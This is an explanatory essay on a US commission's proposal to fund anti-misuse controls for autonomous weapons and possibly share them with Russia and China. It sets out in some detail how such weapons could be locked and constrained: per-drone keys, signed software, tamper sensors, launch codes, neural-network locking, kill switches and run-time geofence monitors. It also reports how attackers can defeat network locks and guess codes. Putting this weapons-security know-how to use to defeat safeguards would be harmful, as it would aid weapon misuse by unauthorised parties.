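# Should the United States fund controls for autonomous weapons and share them with Russia, China and other states?

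## What did the commission propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. American weapons have had some autonomous functions for more than eighty years, but artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of tasks a weapon can carry out alone, and many of the parts are now sold openly. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on national security and defence needs relating to AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman, according to The Cipher Brief. The commission published its final report on 1 March 2021.

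Most of that report is about adopting AI faster, but one chapter, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, covers the weapons' risks. In it, the commissioners advised the Department of Defense (DoD, now also called the Department of War) and the Department of Energy (DOE) to fund research into features that keep autonomous weapons out of unauthorised hands. They added that the United States might share the results with Russia, China or other countries.

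### Which weapons, and what counts as spread

The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This covers more than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, because it includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which can fire without further input. One example is a ship's defences that shoot down a salvo of missiles while the crew watches. Under the Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), supervised defences of this kind can skip the approval by senior officials that most other autonomous weapons need both before development and before fielding.

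The definition binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that it does not cover the CIA and that the United States has no government-wide policy. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to a Bloomberg story republished in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. This vagueness is a serious obstacle to a treaty but matters much less for a lock, since a stolen armed drone is dangerous whether or not it picks its own targets.

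Proliferation means the spread of a weapon, its design or its software to states or groups that did not have it. Software can be emailed across a border, while a weapon has to be physically transported. In a discussion from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2021), the policy researcher Helen Toner worried that large countries with large budgets may develop technologies that disproportionately help smaller actors.

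### The recommendation, sentence by sentence

The commission devotes four sentences to the subject, on printed page 101. It first acknowledges that the spread of autonomous weapons is hard to control because AI algorithms are often open-source, have civilian as well as military uses, and pass easily from one user to another. An endnote cites a different chapter on the problems with export controls on algorithms.

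The commissioners then set aside a large part of the problem. Makeshift weapons, assembled mainly from commercial components, would be "particularly difficult to control via regulation", so they left these to intelligence sharing and domestic law enforcement. No built-in lock can help there, because the person who builds the weapon would also have to install the lock. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which circulated that January, predicted that cheap, lethal drones would become common. It cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against Armenia in 2020 as confirmation that autonomous military capabilities were already spreading.

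For more sophisticated weapons, the commission wanted the government to "double down" on "proliferation-resistant features", such as standardised ways to stop unauthorised users from operating a weapon, and ways to stop them from reprogramming it by changing key system parameters. "Double down" is accurate. The Department of Defense first issued its directive in 2012, and the version in force when the commission wrote already called for anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to the harm that would follow if outsiders took over a system. The commission mainly added the word "standardized". A safeguard built to a common standard can be used in many weapons and, at least in principle, in another country's weapons.

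Only the last of the four sentences covers funding and sharing with other countries. The two departments "should fund" technical research on such methods. The United States could then offer the results to Moscow, Beijing and perhaps other governments, "if appropriate", so that some kinds of autonomous weapon would be less likely to spread or escape control. The commissioners recommended the funding outright but qualified their suggestion about sharing. They named no sum for either, and they wrote no separate implementation plan for the chapter because, they said, the chapter already described the necessary actions.

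The commission's web summary of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* omits the idea of sharing. Its account of this recommendation ends after the features against unauthorised use and reprogramming, probably because the text was shortened and not because the commission had second thoughts. The sentence on sharing and its endnote were already in the January draft and did not change after the public comment period. A table in the final chapter also lists the features again, with the proposal to "potentially share them with Russia and China".

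The commissioners did not argue at length for sharing the controls with rivals, but presumably they reasoned that a Chinese or Russian weapon stolen by a militia would endanger people well beyond China or Russia, including American troops. Three research organisations, GCRI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI, had also urged the commission to support agreements with allied and non-allied nations to limit the spread of autonomous weapons to terrorists, rogue states and criminal syndicates. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) also called for American technical advice on AI safety for countries that receive security assistance. It is not known whether this letter prompted the commission's sentence on sharing, and giving technology to Russia goes well beyond what the organisations requested.

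The commissioners also did not explain why they named DOE. The most likely reason is that DOE runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose engineers have long experience of securing weapons against misuse. That would fit with the only precedent the commissioners cited for sharing, a nuclear lock, and with their decision to give DOE and DoD a joint lead on verifying arms control agreements, which the laboratories have also worked on.

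### Four ways to lose control

"Loss of control" appears in the sentence on sharing without a definition. In the 2012 directive the phrase was narrow: officials there wrote of losing control of a system "to unauthorized parties". Most people who talk about AI mean something broader. Here it covers both cases: someone unauthorised uses or alters a weapon, or the weapon acts in ways that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Four quite different failures fit under that description, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. (The examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents.)

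Weapons that work as designed can still be used by an unauthorised person. For example, a militia might overrun a depot and launch the loitering munitions it finds there.

A disgruntled technician, or an army that has captured the weapon, could reprogram it by changing its list of targets or the boundaries of the area where it may attack. The next authorised launch would then hit something the commander never chose.

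*Malfunction.* Nobody hostile has touched the weapon, and its recognition software takes a bus for an armoured carrier.

Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict without anyone planning it. Suppose two navies' automated defences meet at sea. One classifies the other's evasive turn as the start of an attack and fires, and the other fires back before either captain understands what is happening. This could happen even if each system is working as its designers intended.

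Some evidence supports the concern about escalation. GCRI and its co-authors cited a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A wargame can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen. At the commission's public meetings in January 2021, a commissioner from Microsoft raised a related concern that militaries would feel pressure to build machines that react quickly, and that these machines could escalate conflicts, according to a Reuters story published by BreakingNews.ie as *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*.

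The features the commission asked for address unauthorised use and reprogramming, but not malfunction or escalation between machines under proper authority. The same chapter has other proposals for those problems. The commission wanted rigorous testing at home and common standards of practice with allies to reduce malfunction. To limit escalation, it wanted talks with Russia and China, and perhaps an agreement on "autonomous incidents" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would block automatic escalation in specified situations unless a human intervened. Such a tripwire is arguably a control method too, since it is a technical feature that keeps a weapon within its orders, but the commission did not list it among the features to fund and share.

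### The nuclear lock and endnote 32

In endnote 32, the commission gives the precedent for sharing. By its account, the United States shared permissive action link (PAL) technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. A PAL is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorised code. A thief or mutinous officer without the code therefore cannot use the weapon as its makers intended. The lock does not increase the weapon's range, accuracy or explosive power, and it does not protect against a bad decision by someone who has the code.

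After citing the precedent, the commissioners immediately wrote that it was "not clear" that AI has an equivalent of the PAL. They said an equivalent would have to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation by an AI system without significantly increasing that system's military performance. Even if somebody developed such a technology, cooperation would still need a case-by-case decision.

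This test is harder to pass than it looks. Elsewhere in the chapter, the commissioners called misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements in combat, and they expected more accurate target recognition to reduce civilian deaths. But it would also help a weapon hit more of what its owner wants to hit. Giving the Russian army such software would make Russian weapons safer for bystanders but deadlier for the Ukrainians they target, so it would fail the test because it improves the weapons' performance.

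By contrast, a code check at launch leaves the weapon's aim unchanged, so it easily meets the condition on performance. It also reduces the risk that a thief or mutineer starts a fight that no government ordered. But it does nothing to prevent an accident with a weapon whose operators entered the right code. The commissioners wrote "unauthorized or accidental", and if "or" has its usual meaning, a code check qualifies. If they wanted a single technology that addresses both dangers, a code check does not qualify, and most of the remaining candidates also improve the weapon's performance. The commissioners did not say which they meant, how large a gain in performance counts as significant, or who should judge.

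### The rest of the chapter

The recommendation follows four general judgements. The commissioners held that militaries can lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons, provided a human commander authorises the use, and that existing DoD procedures are good enough to ensure that the United States does so. They saw little evidence that its competitors have equally rigorous procedures, and they opposed a global ban on these weapons.

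The commission opposed a ban for three reasons. States had failed to agree on a definition of the weapons since United Nations talks began in 2014. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside other countries' weapons, which no government is likely to grant. And promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mostly constrain the states that keep their word. Work, the vice chairman, also made a humanitarian argument. He expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes in battle than people do, according to Dastin and Dave (2021) in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. The commission softened its opposition slightly between drafts, writing in January that a ban "is not" in the interest of American or international security, and in March that it is "not currently" so.

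The panel preferred work against proliferation to a treaty, according to the Reuters story, and the research on locks is part of that work. Supporters of a ban have good reason to find this research irrelevant. East Asia Forum's *Human decisions still needed in artificial intelligence for war* (2021) objects that humanity would relinquish its judgement to algorithms in war, and a lock that keeps a weapon in its owner's hands does not address that objection.

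The commissioners' doubts about Russia and China are a reason to share controls, because if those countries' weapons are the most likely to go astray, they need controls the most. The evidence for those doubts was modest. The commissioners noted that neither country had published anything like the American directive, that Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and that China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions. For their Chinese example, the Blowfish A3, they relied on the manufacturer's advertising. Their January draft said that China was "actively proliferating" autonomous weapons, but they dropped the phrase from the final text. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a country without safeguards from one that does not publish them.

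Offering Russia technology while thinking its promises empty is less contradictory than it seems. A state that promises not to build a weapon has a reason to cheat, because the promise restrains it. But a government might lock its own weapons for purely selfish reasons, since a lock protects it from mutineers, thieves and enemies who capture the weapons. The United States would have no way of knowing whether a government had installed the locks.

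The commission addressed that gap in a separate recommendation, just before the one on proliferation. It said DoD and DOE should develop technology that gives other countries confidence that an autonomous weapon is working as intended, without exposing sensitive details of its operation. One possibility it raised was a weapon that keeps operating records that outsiders can authenticate and inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. Verification shows other states how a weapon has behaved, whereas a control method limits who can use the weapon and what it can do, whether or not anyone is watching. A country could want either without the other, and funding research on one does not automatically produce the other.

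### Funding and sharing

The commissioners put funding research on these controls and sharing them into one sentence, but they are separate questions. A country with autonomous weapons has reason to put controls on them even if it never shares those controls. That reason is growing stronger. Under an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A memorandum of 30 September 2026 put the Pentagon on course to have a dedicated command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, the National Law Review reported in *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

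Sharing controls requires much more than funding research on them. The method must work, pass the test in endnote 32, and be one that a rival would accept and install. Someone can consistently support the research and oppose giving any of it to Russia or China. But the decision to share affects the research early on. If engineers expect to share a lock, they have to design it so that a rival who knows how it works still cannot open the American version, and that is much easier to do at the start of the research than at the end.

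## How can an autonomous weapon be locked against unauthorised users and reprogramming?

A digital lock can keep out someone who knows its entire design, as long as the key, a long random number, stays secret. Bank cards and mobile phones have worked this way for decades, so most of what the commission asked for already exists in some form. The hard part is fitting such a lock to a weapon that soldiers must launch quickly, that an enemy will try to jam, and that often comes down in enemy territory.

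This example follows a hypothetical loitering munition, one of a batch of 1,000, from the factory to its target to show how the parts fit together. The munition carries a camera, a small computer, a neural network trained to recognise armoured vehicles, and a warhead.

### One key or a thousand?

The maker has to put a secret key into each drone before it leaves the factory, so that the drone can later check whether a user is authorised. It is easiest to put the same key into all 1,000 drones. Any unit can then launch any drone, and the army has only one key to protect. But an enemy who extracts that key from one crashed drone can unlock the other 999.

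Giving each weapon its own key limits the damage if one is captured. One way to create separate keys is to use the tiny irregularities that manufacturing leaves in every chip. A circuit called a physical unclonable function turns these irregularities into a number that no other chip will produce. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) applies this to groups of drones. According to its security analysis, someone who captures a drone can extract that drone's secret from its hardware but learns nothing about any other drone's. Once the owners detect the capture, their ground station adds the drone to a revocation list, and the rest of the fleet stops accepting it. Until then, the fleet still accepts the captured drone, and jamming can delay the updated list.

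Separate keys also mean more administration. Someone has to know which key unlocks which drone, get the right keys to the right unit, and replace the ones that go missing. A stolen list of all 1,000 keys is as bad as a stolen shared key. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the directive on protecting American weapons from being taken apart and studied, requires a weapon's protection plan to include a key management plan where applicable.

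### Signed software

The factory also loads the software, which is protected mainly by a digital signature. The army computes this signature from the finished program and a private key, which never leaves its premises, and attaches it to the program. The drone carries only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. An enemy who takes the drone apart therefore finds nothing he could use to sign his own software.

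The drone checks its software every time it starts. A small program, fixed permanently in the chip, checks the signature on the next program before handing over control. That program checks the one after it, and so on until everything is running. If anyone has changed even one character, the signature no longer matches, and the drone either stays off or reloads the last version that passed. A version counter stops people from loading an old release that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

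The commission also worried about people who change a weapon's settings, which signing the programs does not prevent. A thief who can edit the target list can change what the weapon attacks without altering its program. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, warns that unsigned updates let attackers run their own code, which can alter how the drone flies or disable its safety features. It also warns that attackers can change or delete flight settings and keys stored in unprotected memory. The survey recommends secure storage and an integrity check before the drone accepts any configuration.

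Signing orders is difficult at the front, where missions change from day to day. If only headquarters can sign a new target area, a unit that loses contact cannot give its drones a new task, but if every battalion has signing equipment, the enemy will eventually capture a set. A sensible compromise would let battalions sign places and times while only headquarters signs the recognition software.

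A signature shows who approved the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the software works well. Software that mistakes buses for armoured carriers can still have a valid signature. Signing also fails if a spy steals the private key or an insider signs something he should not. It offers little protection against bad hardware, and the drone survey describes malicious components that enter during manufacture and may lie dormant until the drone is in flight.

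### The housing

These protections all depend on the keys in the chip staying secret, so the drone's housing contains sensors that detect tampering, such as a fine mesh of wires around the circuit board. A small battery keeps the sensors running while the drone is in storage. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the circuit erases the keys. The drone still has its motor, camera and explosive, but its computer can no longer unlock anything.

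Civilian engineers already grade tamper protection using FIPS 140-3, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that sets four levels of security for the cryptographic equipment federal departments use. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, the lowest level needs only production-grade components, and level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. At level 3, the module has a strong enclosure and must erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering at a cover or door. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. A maker of cheap drones would probably not go as far as level 4, since every sensor adds cost and weight to a machine that flies once.

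*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes an "active protection system" in some of these weapons that senses attempts to reach critical components and then damages or destroys those components without waiting for a human decision. In a drone, the equivalent might be a small explosive charge that breaks the main chip. It would give better protection than erasure, but people who store and repair the drones would have to work near an explosive.

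The Pentagon makes modest claims for such measures. Its directive defines anti-tamper work as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" exploitation, and the Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* lists four approaches: deter, impede, detect and respond. Delay is the more realistic aim, because attackers have beaten many protections of this kind in civilian products, and a state laboratory with enough crashed drones can ruin fifty before it succeeds. If every drone has its own key, that success exposes only one drone's key instead of a key shared by the whole fleet.

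The directive covers exports as well as American forces' own weapons. It bases the level of protection on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the weapon will be, and few weapons are more exposed than a munition that flies over enemy lines. But its purpose, unlike the commission's, is to stop foreign engineers from copying American technology, devising countermeasures, or altering a system after reverse-engineering it. A weapon could meet that aim and still fire for anyone who picked it up and didn't tamper with it.

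No housing protects the explosive, so someone who wants only the warhead, or who plans to replace all the electronics, does not need the keys.

### At the launch site

When the drone reaches a launch site with its keys intact, an operator plugs in a token, which holds a secret key much like a bank card does. The drone sends the token a random number, and the token combines it with the secret key and returns the result. The drone checks the result and keeps the warhead disconnected if it is wrong. Because the number is new each time, an enemy who records the exchange cannot replay it later.

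A token alone would let anyone who robs the operator launch the drone, so the operator also types in a code. Suppose the code has six digits, chosen at random and different for every drone, and the drone allows ten tries. There are a million possible codes, so someone who finds the drone and its token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. If an enemy captured all 1,000 drones with their tokens, he would have about a 1 in 100 chance of unlocking any of them by guessing.

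The code's security depends almost entirely on the try limit. Without it, someone who finds the weapon and enters one guess a second will get through every six-digit code in about 11.6 days, and on average will succeed in half that time. Two more digits would extend the 11.6 days to a little over three years, but the code would be harder to remember under fire.

Sharing one code across the fleet would also mean that one correct guess could unlock many drones. The finder could try ten codes on the first drone, ten different ones on the second, and so on through the batch, for 10,000 guesses in all. He would have a 1% chance of finding the code, which would then open every drone he had not already locked with wrong guesses. The expected number of unlocked drones would rise from 0.01 to about 5.

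If ten wrong codes permanently disable a drone, a saboteur with an afternoon in the depot can disable the whole batch. The drone could instead impose a long wait after the tenth failure or require a supervisor to unlock it with a special token. The owner could then use the drone again, but a thief would have more time and more tries. In either case, the tamper-resistant chip must store the count of failed attempts, or the thief will reset it.

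With the lock described so far, a single person can launch the drone. To guard against a rogue operator, the army can require two people to supply the code together. How it divides the code matters, because if each person knows three of the six digits, either one needs to guess only the other three, which have 1,000 possibilities. With ten tries, a rogue operator has a 1 in 100 chance of launching alone, a thousand times higher than a stranger's.

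A simple remedy is to give each person a full six-digit number and have the drone add the two and keep the last six digits of the sum. If the first person holds 482,915 and the second holds 730,264, the sum is 1,213,179 and the code is 213,179. As long as the army picked one of the numbers at random, someone who knows only one of them still faces a million equally likely codes, and his chance goes back to 1 in 100,000. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. More elaborate versions let any two people out of five open the lock, which helps if some of the five are dead or unavailable.

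The two-person rule, which the Department of Defense calls the most important part of procedural security, requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised action by the other. Splitting a code between two soldiers does not by itself ensure this, because the second may enter his part without checking what the first is doing.

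An authorised operator acting under threat will still pass all of these checks, and so will two who agree to break the rules.

### The recognition model

The neural network that picks out armoured vehicles needs separate protection because it makes the drone autonomous and a thief can copy it. The usual method is to encrypt the file that stores it. The processor receives the decryption key only after the start-up and operator checks succeed. It then decrypts the network inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip that other programs cannot read. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI on mobile devices, describes one such design, Offline Model Guard, which confirms that the environment is genuine before the environment receives the encrypted model. Without the key, the file is unusable and the drone cannot select a target.

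It is safer to keep part of the key on the operator's token than to store the whole key in the weapon. Someone who captures a drone in its crate then cannot recover the full key by taking the drone apart. Nuclear designers follow a similar rule. They may not store the signal that conveys human intent in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The six-digit code would not be enough without the token, because an attacker who copied the file could use a computer to try a million codes very quickly, with no limit on attempts. The token can hold a key far too long to guess.

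Once an encrypted network is decrypted, anyone who obtains it can use it, so researchers have tried to build the lock into the network itself. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) calls this active locking and contrasts it with passive verification, which only helps owners prove afterwards that a stolen model was theirs. Such proof does little for an army whose drone has been captured, though it may help a company that can sue.

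Designs differ in where they put the secret:

- In a user's key. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) rescales the network's internal numbers so that the sums come out right only when the user's key supplies the missing factors. The owner can authorise new users without changing the deployed model, which would suit a unit whose operators rotate.
- In the processor. *LLA* (2025) shuffles values partway through the calculation, and only an accelerator chip that holds the right key can put them back in order. The proposal claims that the cost in speed, power and chip area is negligible.
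- In the input. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a network to answer properly only when a signal from an approved device accompanies the image. Its training data pair images that lack the signal with random wrong labels, so that a thief gets useless predictions.

According to *LymphNode* (2026), some of these locks require the owner to retrain the whole network, others need permanent access to the original training data, and some that encrypt the parameters must decrypt them for every query. Such repeated decryption is a serious burden for a drone that analyses many camera frames a second. Updates are another difficulty, since an army will want to improve its recognition software often. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* deals with this by confining every authorised update to a small secret set of weights, which stays inside the protected part of the chip.

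Most of this research aims to protect commercial models from theft, and the way these locks fail is worrying in a weapon. A stolen model that mislabels photographs is worthless to a thief, as the owner intends, but an armed drone that mislabels what it sees may attack a bus. The same could happen to the rightful owner if a faulty chip garbles the key, and he might get no warning because the drone would appear to be working. A weapon with a locked network therefore needs an ordinary check that runs first and keeps the warhead disconnected when the key is wrong. The network lock can then protect the file if it is copied, but it should never be used to decide whether an armed drone may fly.

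The best measurements of how well such locks hold come from a related technique, non-transferable learning, in which developers train a network to work on approved data and fail on everything else. Early tests, in 2022 and 2023, suggested that it could survive attackers who had up to 30% of the approved data. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) tested five methods against 15 attacks and found them much less robust than the earlier results had suggested.

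In their main attack experiments, the approved images came from one public collection of small photographs and the blocked images from another. An ordinary network trained on the approved images got 65.7% of the blocked ones right. The locks cut this to between about 10% and 25%, and guessing would give roughly 10%. The researchers then tried to break the locks, as an attacker with the network and a tenth of the training data could. Ordinary retraining on approved images did little against most of the locks, but a specialised attack undid much of the protection in all five. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on approved images across nine sets of data, to show how much the locks reduce accuracy for the owner.

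| Locking method | Blocked images right, lock intact | Blocked images right, after attack | Approved images right, nine-set average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 65.7% | – | 83.0% |
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 76.3% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.6% | 61.0% | 76.9% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 79.0% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 74.4% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 69.6% |

Four of the five locked networks ended up within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a network with no lock. Attackers who had only blocked images, without labels, could still bring accuracy back to between 42% and 64% with the most effective attack on each lock. Hong and colleagues ran all of these experiments on consumer graphics cards, so an attacker would not need a state's resources.

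These experiments used 64-by-64-pixel pictures and locks that depend on the type of image. Hong and colleagues say the same training can produce a network that works only on images carrying a secret mark, which is closer to an operator's key, but their attack figures do not cover that version. Locks held in hardware may also do better, because an attacker must first get at the network. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a lock inside the network once an enemy can read and retrain it. The *SoK* survey lists a similar weakness in phones as an open problem. The code that enforces the lock runs on a device in the user's hands, so the user can take it apart or modify it, as an enemy could with a captured drone.

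### Switching the drone off

The token and the keypad cannot stop the drone after launch. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which its directive on autonomous weapons repeats, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. The same mechanism can disable a stolen drone.

One way to disable a stolen drone is by radio command. The drone checks that the command carries a valid signature and a serial number the army has never used before, so that an enemy cannot disable the fleet with a forged or recorded message. If the command passes both checks, the drone disconnects its warhead and erases its keys. The drone stays armed if jamming or a hillside blocks the signal, or if a thief keeps the drone in a cellar where the signal cannot reach it.

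A timer has the opposite weakness. Suppose the drone's authorisation lapses after 72 hours unless an operator renews it with a token. A militia that overruns the depot then has three days at most, and cutting the drone off from its owner only brings the deadline closer. But a loyal unit that loses touch with whoever issues the renewals will also see its drones go dead, perhaps in the middle of a siege. The timer needs a clock that runs without outside power and that nobody can set back. (Limits on how long and where a drone may hunt once it is in the air are a different use of the clock, and belong with the controls on the drone's behaviour.)

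Some nuclear weapons have a comparable feature. The Department of Defense describes a command disablement system that lets people make a warhead inoperable without an explosion. Someone must start the system by hand.

A drone still locked in its crate is much easier to protect than one that crashes without exploding, which is probably the hardest case. The crashed drone lands close to the enemy, and its operator unlocked it before launch, so its recognition model may already be decrypted. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the working keys only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails, and by having the drone erase them after an impact or when its flight time runs out.

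### Always or never

Every protection described so far also adds a way for the drone to fail. Nuclear engineers call this conflict the always/never rule, because a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. The Department of Defense distinguishes safety, which concerns how parts fail, from reliability, which concerns what has to work. Designers trade safety features against performance, and not every warhead has every feature.

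If the lock on the invented drone wrongly refuses 1% of the time, it would block 10 of 1,000 authorised launches. Six independent checks that each err at that rate would together block about 59. If the fault was a misread token, a second attempt will usually succeed. With a single check and independent errors, only 1 launch in 10,000 would fail twice. Retrying will not help if the battery is dead or a tamper sensor tripped when someone dropped the crate.

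When a lock refuses an authorised user, the cause is usually a lost token, a flat battery, an absent colleague whose approval is required, or a key sent to the wrong unit. The cryptography is seldom at fault, because a correct code always matches. Better organisation and sturdier hardware can reduce these refusals without making the lock easier for a thief to open, so keeping thieves out does not always conflict with letting authorised users in. The conflict is sharper for fingerprint readers and other biometric checks, where a stricter setting rejects more impostors but also more authorised users, such as those with muddy hands.

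Whether the lock is worth ten lost launches depends on how many usable drones the enemy captures. For a rough comparison, assume that the lock stops every finder, that every finder would otherwise use the drone, and that a drone does as much harm in enemy hands as it does good in friendly ones. A 1% refusal rate is then worth accepting if the enemy captures more than one usable drone for every 100 that the army tries to launch. The answer also depends on the weapon. A wrong refusal in an attack drone wastes one shot, and the crew can use another drone, but in an interceptor that guards a ship against incoming missiles, it could lead to the loss of the ship. It would make sense to put strict locks on attack drones and lighter ones on ship interceptors, which in any case stay on board with the crew.

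Commanders will want evidence before they accept any figure for wrong refusals. The nuclear forces have a model for this. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), US Strategic Command treats command and control as something to test, and assigns a probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon. A similar trial for drones would measure how often tired soldiers with cold fingers complete the whole sequence in time.

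If the drone has to contact a server before it will arm, an enemy with a jammer can ground the fleet, so the checks needed for launch must work without a radio link. These checks rely on secrets stored in the drone and at the launch site, where an enemy may capture them, which is why the housing and separate keys are so important. A radio link can still carry revocation lists and shutdown commands, as long as the drone can launch without them.

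Locks also give little protection once someone has opened them. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point about permissive action links, which protect nuclear weapons mainly in transit and storage. It argues that no command system can combine the flexibility needed in war with tight control over the weapons. Troops under attack would probably unlock their drones early and leave them unlocked, just as they keep their rifles loaded. A drone that locks itself again after an hour without a launch would reduce this risk, but soldiers who have to re-enter two codes every hour may start writing them on the crate, where others could read them.

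## How can an autonomous weapon be kept from acting outside its orders?

A soldier with the right token and code can still launch a drone that attacks a bus. Locks don't prevent this, because the soldier is authorised to launch the drone. Engineers can instead limit what the drone can do after launch, and test it beforehand to measure how often it goes wrong. Limits are the easier part, because a simple program can check whether a drone has left a set area on a map, but nobody has a simple program that can tell a bus from an armoured carrier.

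Suppose one of the 1,000 hypothetical loitering munitions has passed all its checks and is now in the air.

### Limits on place, time and target

Before launch, the operator limited the drone to a two-kilometre square, a 30-minute window and one type of target, armoured vehicles. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive leaves the exact times and distances to the people running each mission.

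Tighter limits leave the drone fewer things to attack by mistake. Halving the sides of the square cuts its area, and roughly the number of civilian vehicles inside it, by three quarters.

The type of place where a weapon operates matters at least as much as the size of the area. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude but not in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. While leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, he approved fire on the wrong position, wounding two Rangers, although radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same place. He wants people to keep making the decision to fire, but his experience shows that human approval does not guarantee the right target.

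The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence similarly thought that a weapon operating for a long time in a city may need human authorisation more often than one underwater or in space. Where feasible, it wanted missions to include points at which the weapon cannot continue until a person has reviewed its status. But it opposed requiring approval for every step, because commanders might then use unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

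According to Tan, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, meaning that they attack only targets an operator has selected. A unit under fire can ignore a policy much more easily than it can change signed software.

### Run-time monitors

A neural network helps to steer the drone, and no engineer can check a neural network line by line. A run-time monitor is a much smaller program that runs beside the main controller and can overrule it. It has only a few rules, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Ten times a second, the drone's monitor goes through these steps:

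1. It reads the drone's position, speed and heading, ideally from sensors that the main controller cannot alter.
2. It calculates how much room the drone would need to turn away from the edge of the square.
3. If there is enough room, it passes the controller's command on unchanged.
4. If there is not, it blocks the command, turns the drone back and disconnects the warhead until the drone is well inside the square again.

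Whether the monitor works depends on the second step. Suppose the drone is flying straight at the edge at 40 metres per second and can bank at 45 degrees. Its turning radius is then its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity, or 1,600 ÷ 9.8, about 163 metres. A quarter turn takes 6.4 seconds, during which a tailwind of 10 metres per second carries the drone another 64 metres. With another 5 metres for the gap between checks and 15 for errors in the measured position, the monitor has to take over about 250 metres before the edge.

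A crude monitor that kept the drone 250 metres from every edge would leave it only 56% of the area the commander wanted to cover. A better one accounts for the drone's heading and intervenes only when the drone is about to run out of room.

Jamming makes this harder because, without satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error accumulates. If the error grows by a metre every second, the safety margin reaches a kilometre after twelve and a half minutes. No point in the square is then safely inside it, and the monitor should end the mission. A forged satellite signal is more dangerous than a missing one, because the monitor would enforce the wrong square. The monitor therefore needs a second way to estimate position, so that it can detect a forgery when the two estimates suddenly disagree.

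The principle is well established in aviation. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes the controls from a pilot who has not reacted, and pulls up.

A monitor this simple cannot enforce the limit on target type. To catch every bus that the network mistakes for an armoured carrier, the monitor would have to recognise vehicles better than the network does, which would make it just as hard to test. A simple second check can still reduce these mistakes. If the network mistakes 2% of buses for carriers, and a separate heat sensor wrongly confirms one in ten of those mistakes, the combined error rate falls to 0.2%. This assumes that the two fail independently. In thick smoke both may fail together, and the error rate could be much closer to 2%.

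### When the link fails, or the operator says stop

Someone has to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses contact. If it continues its mission, jamming cannot stop it, but its owner cannot call it off either. If it flies home, an enemy with a jammer can send the whole fleet back to its launch crews with live warheads. A reasonable compromise is to let the drone finish an attack on a target that an operator has already confirmed but not choose a new one.

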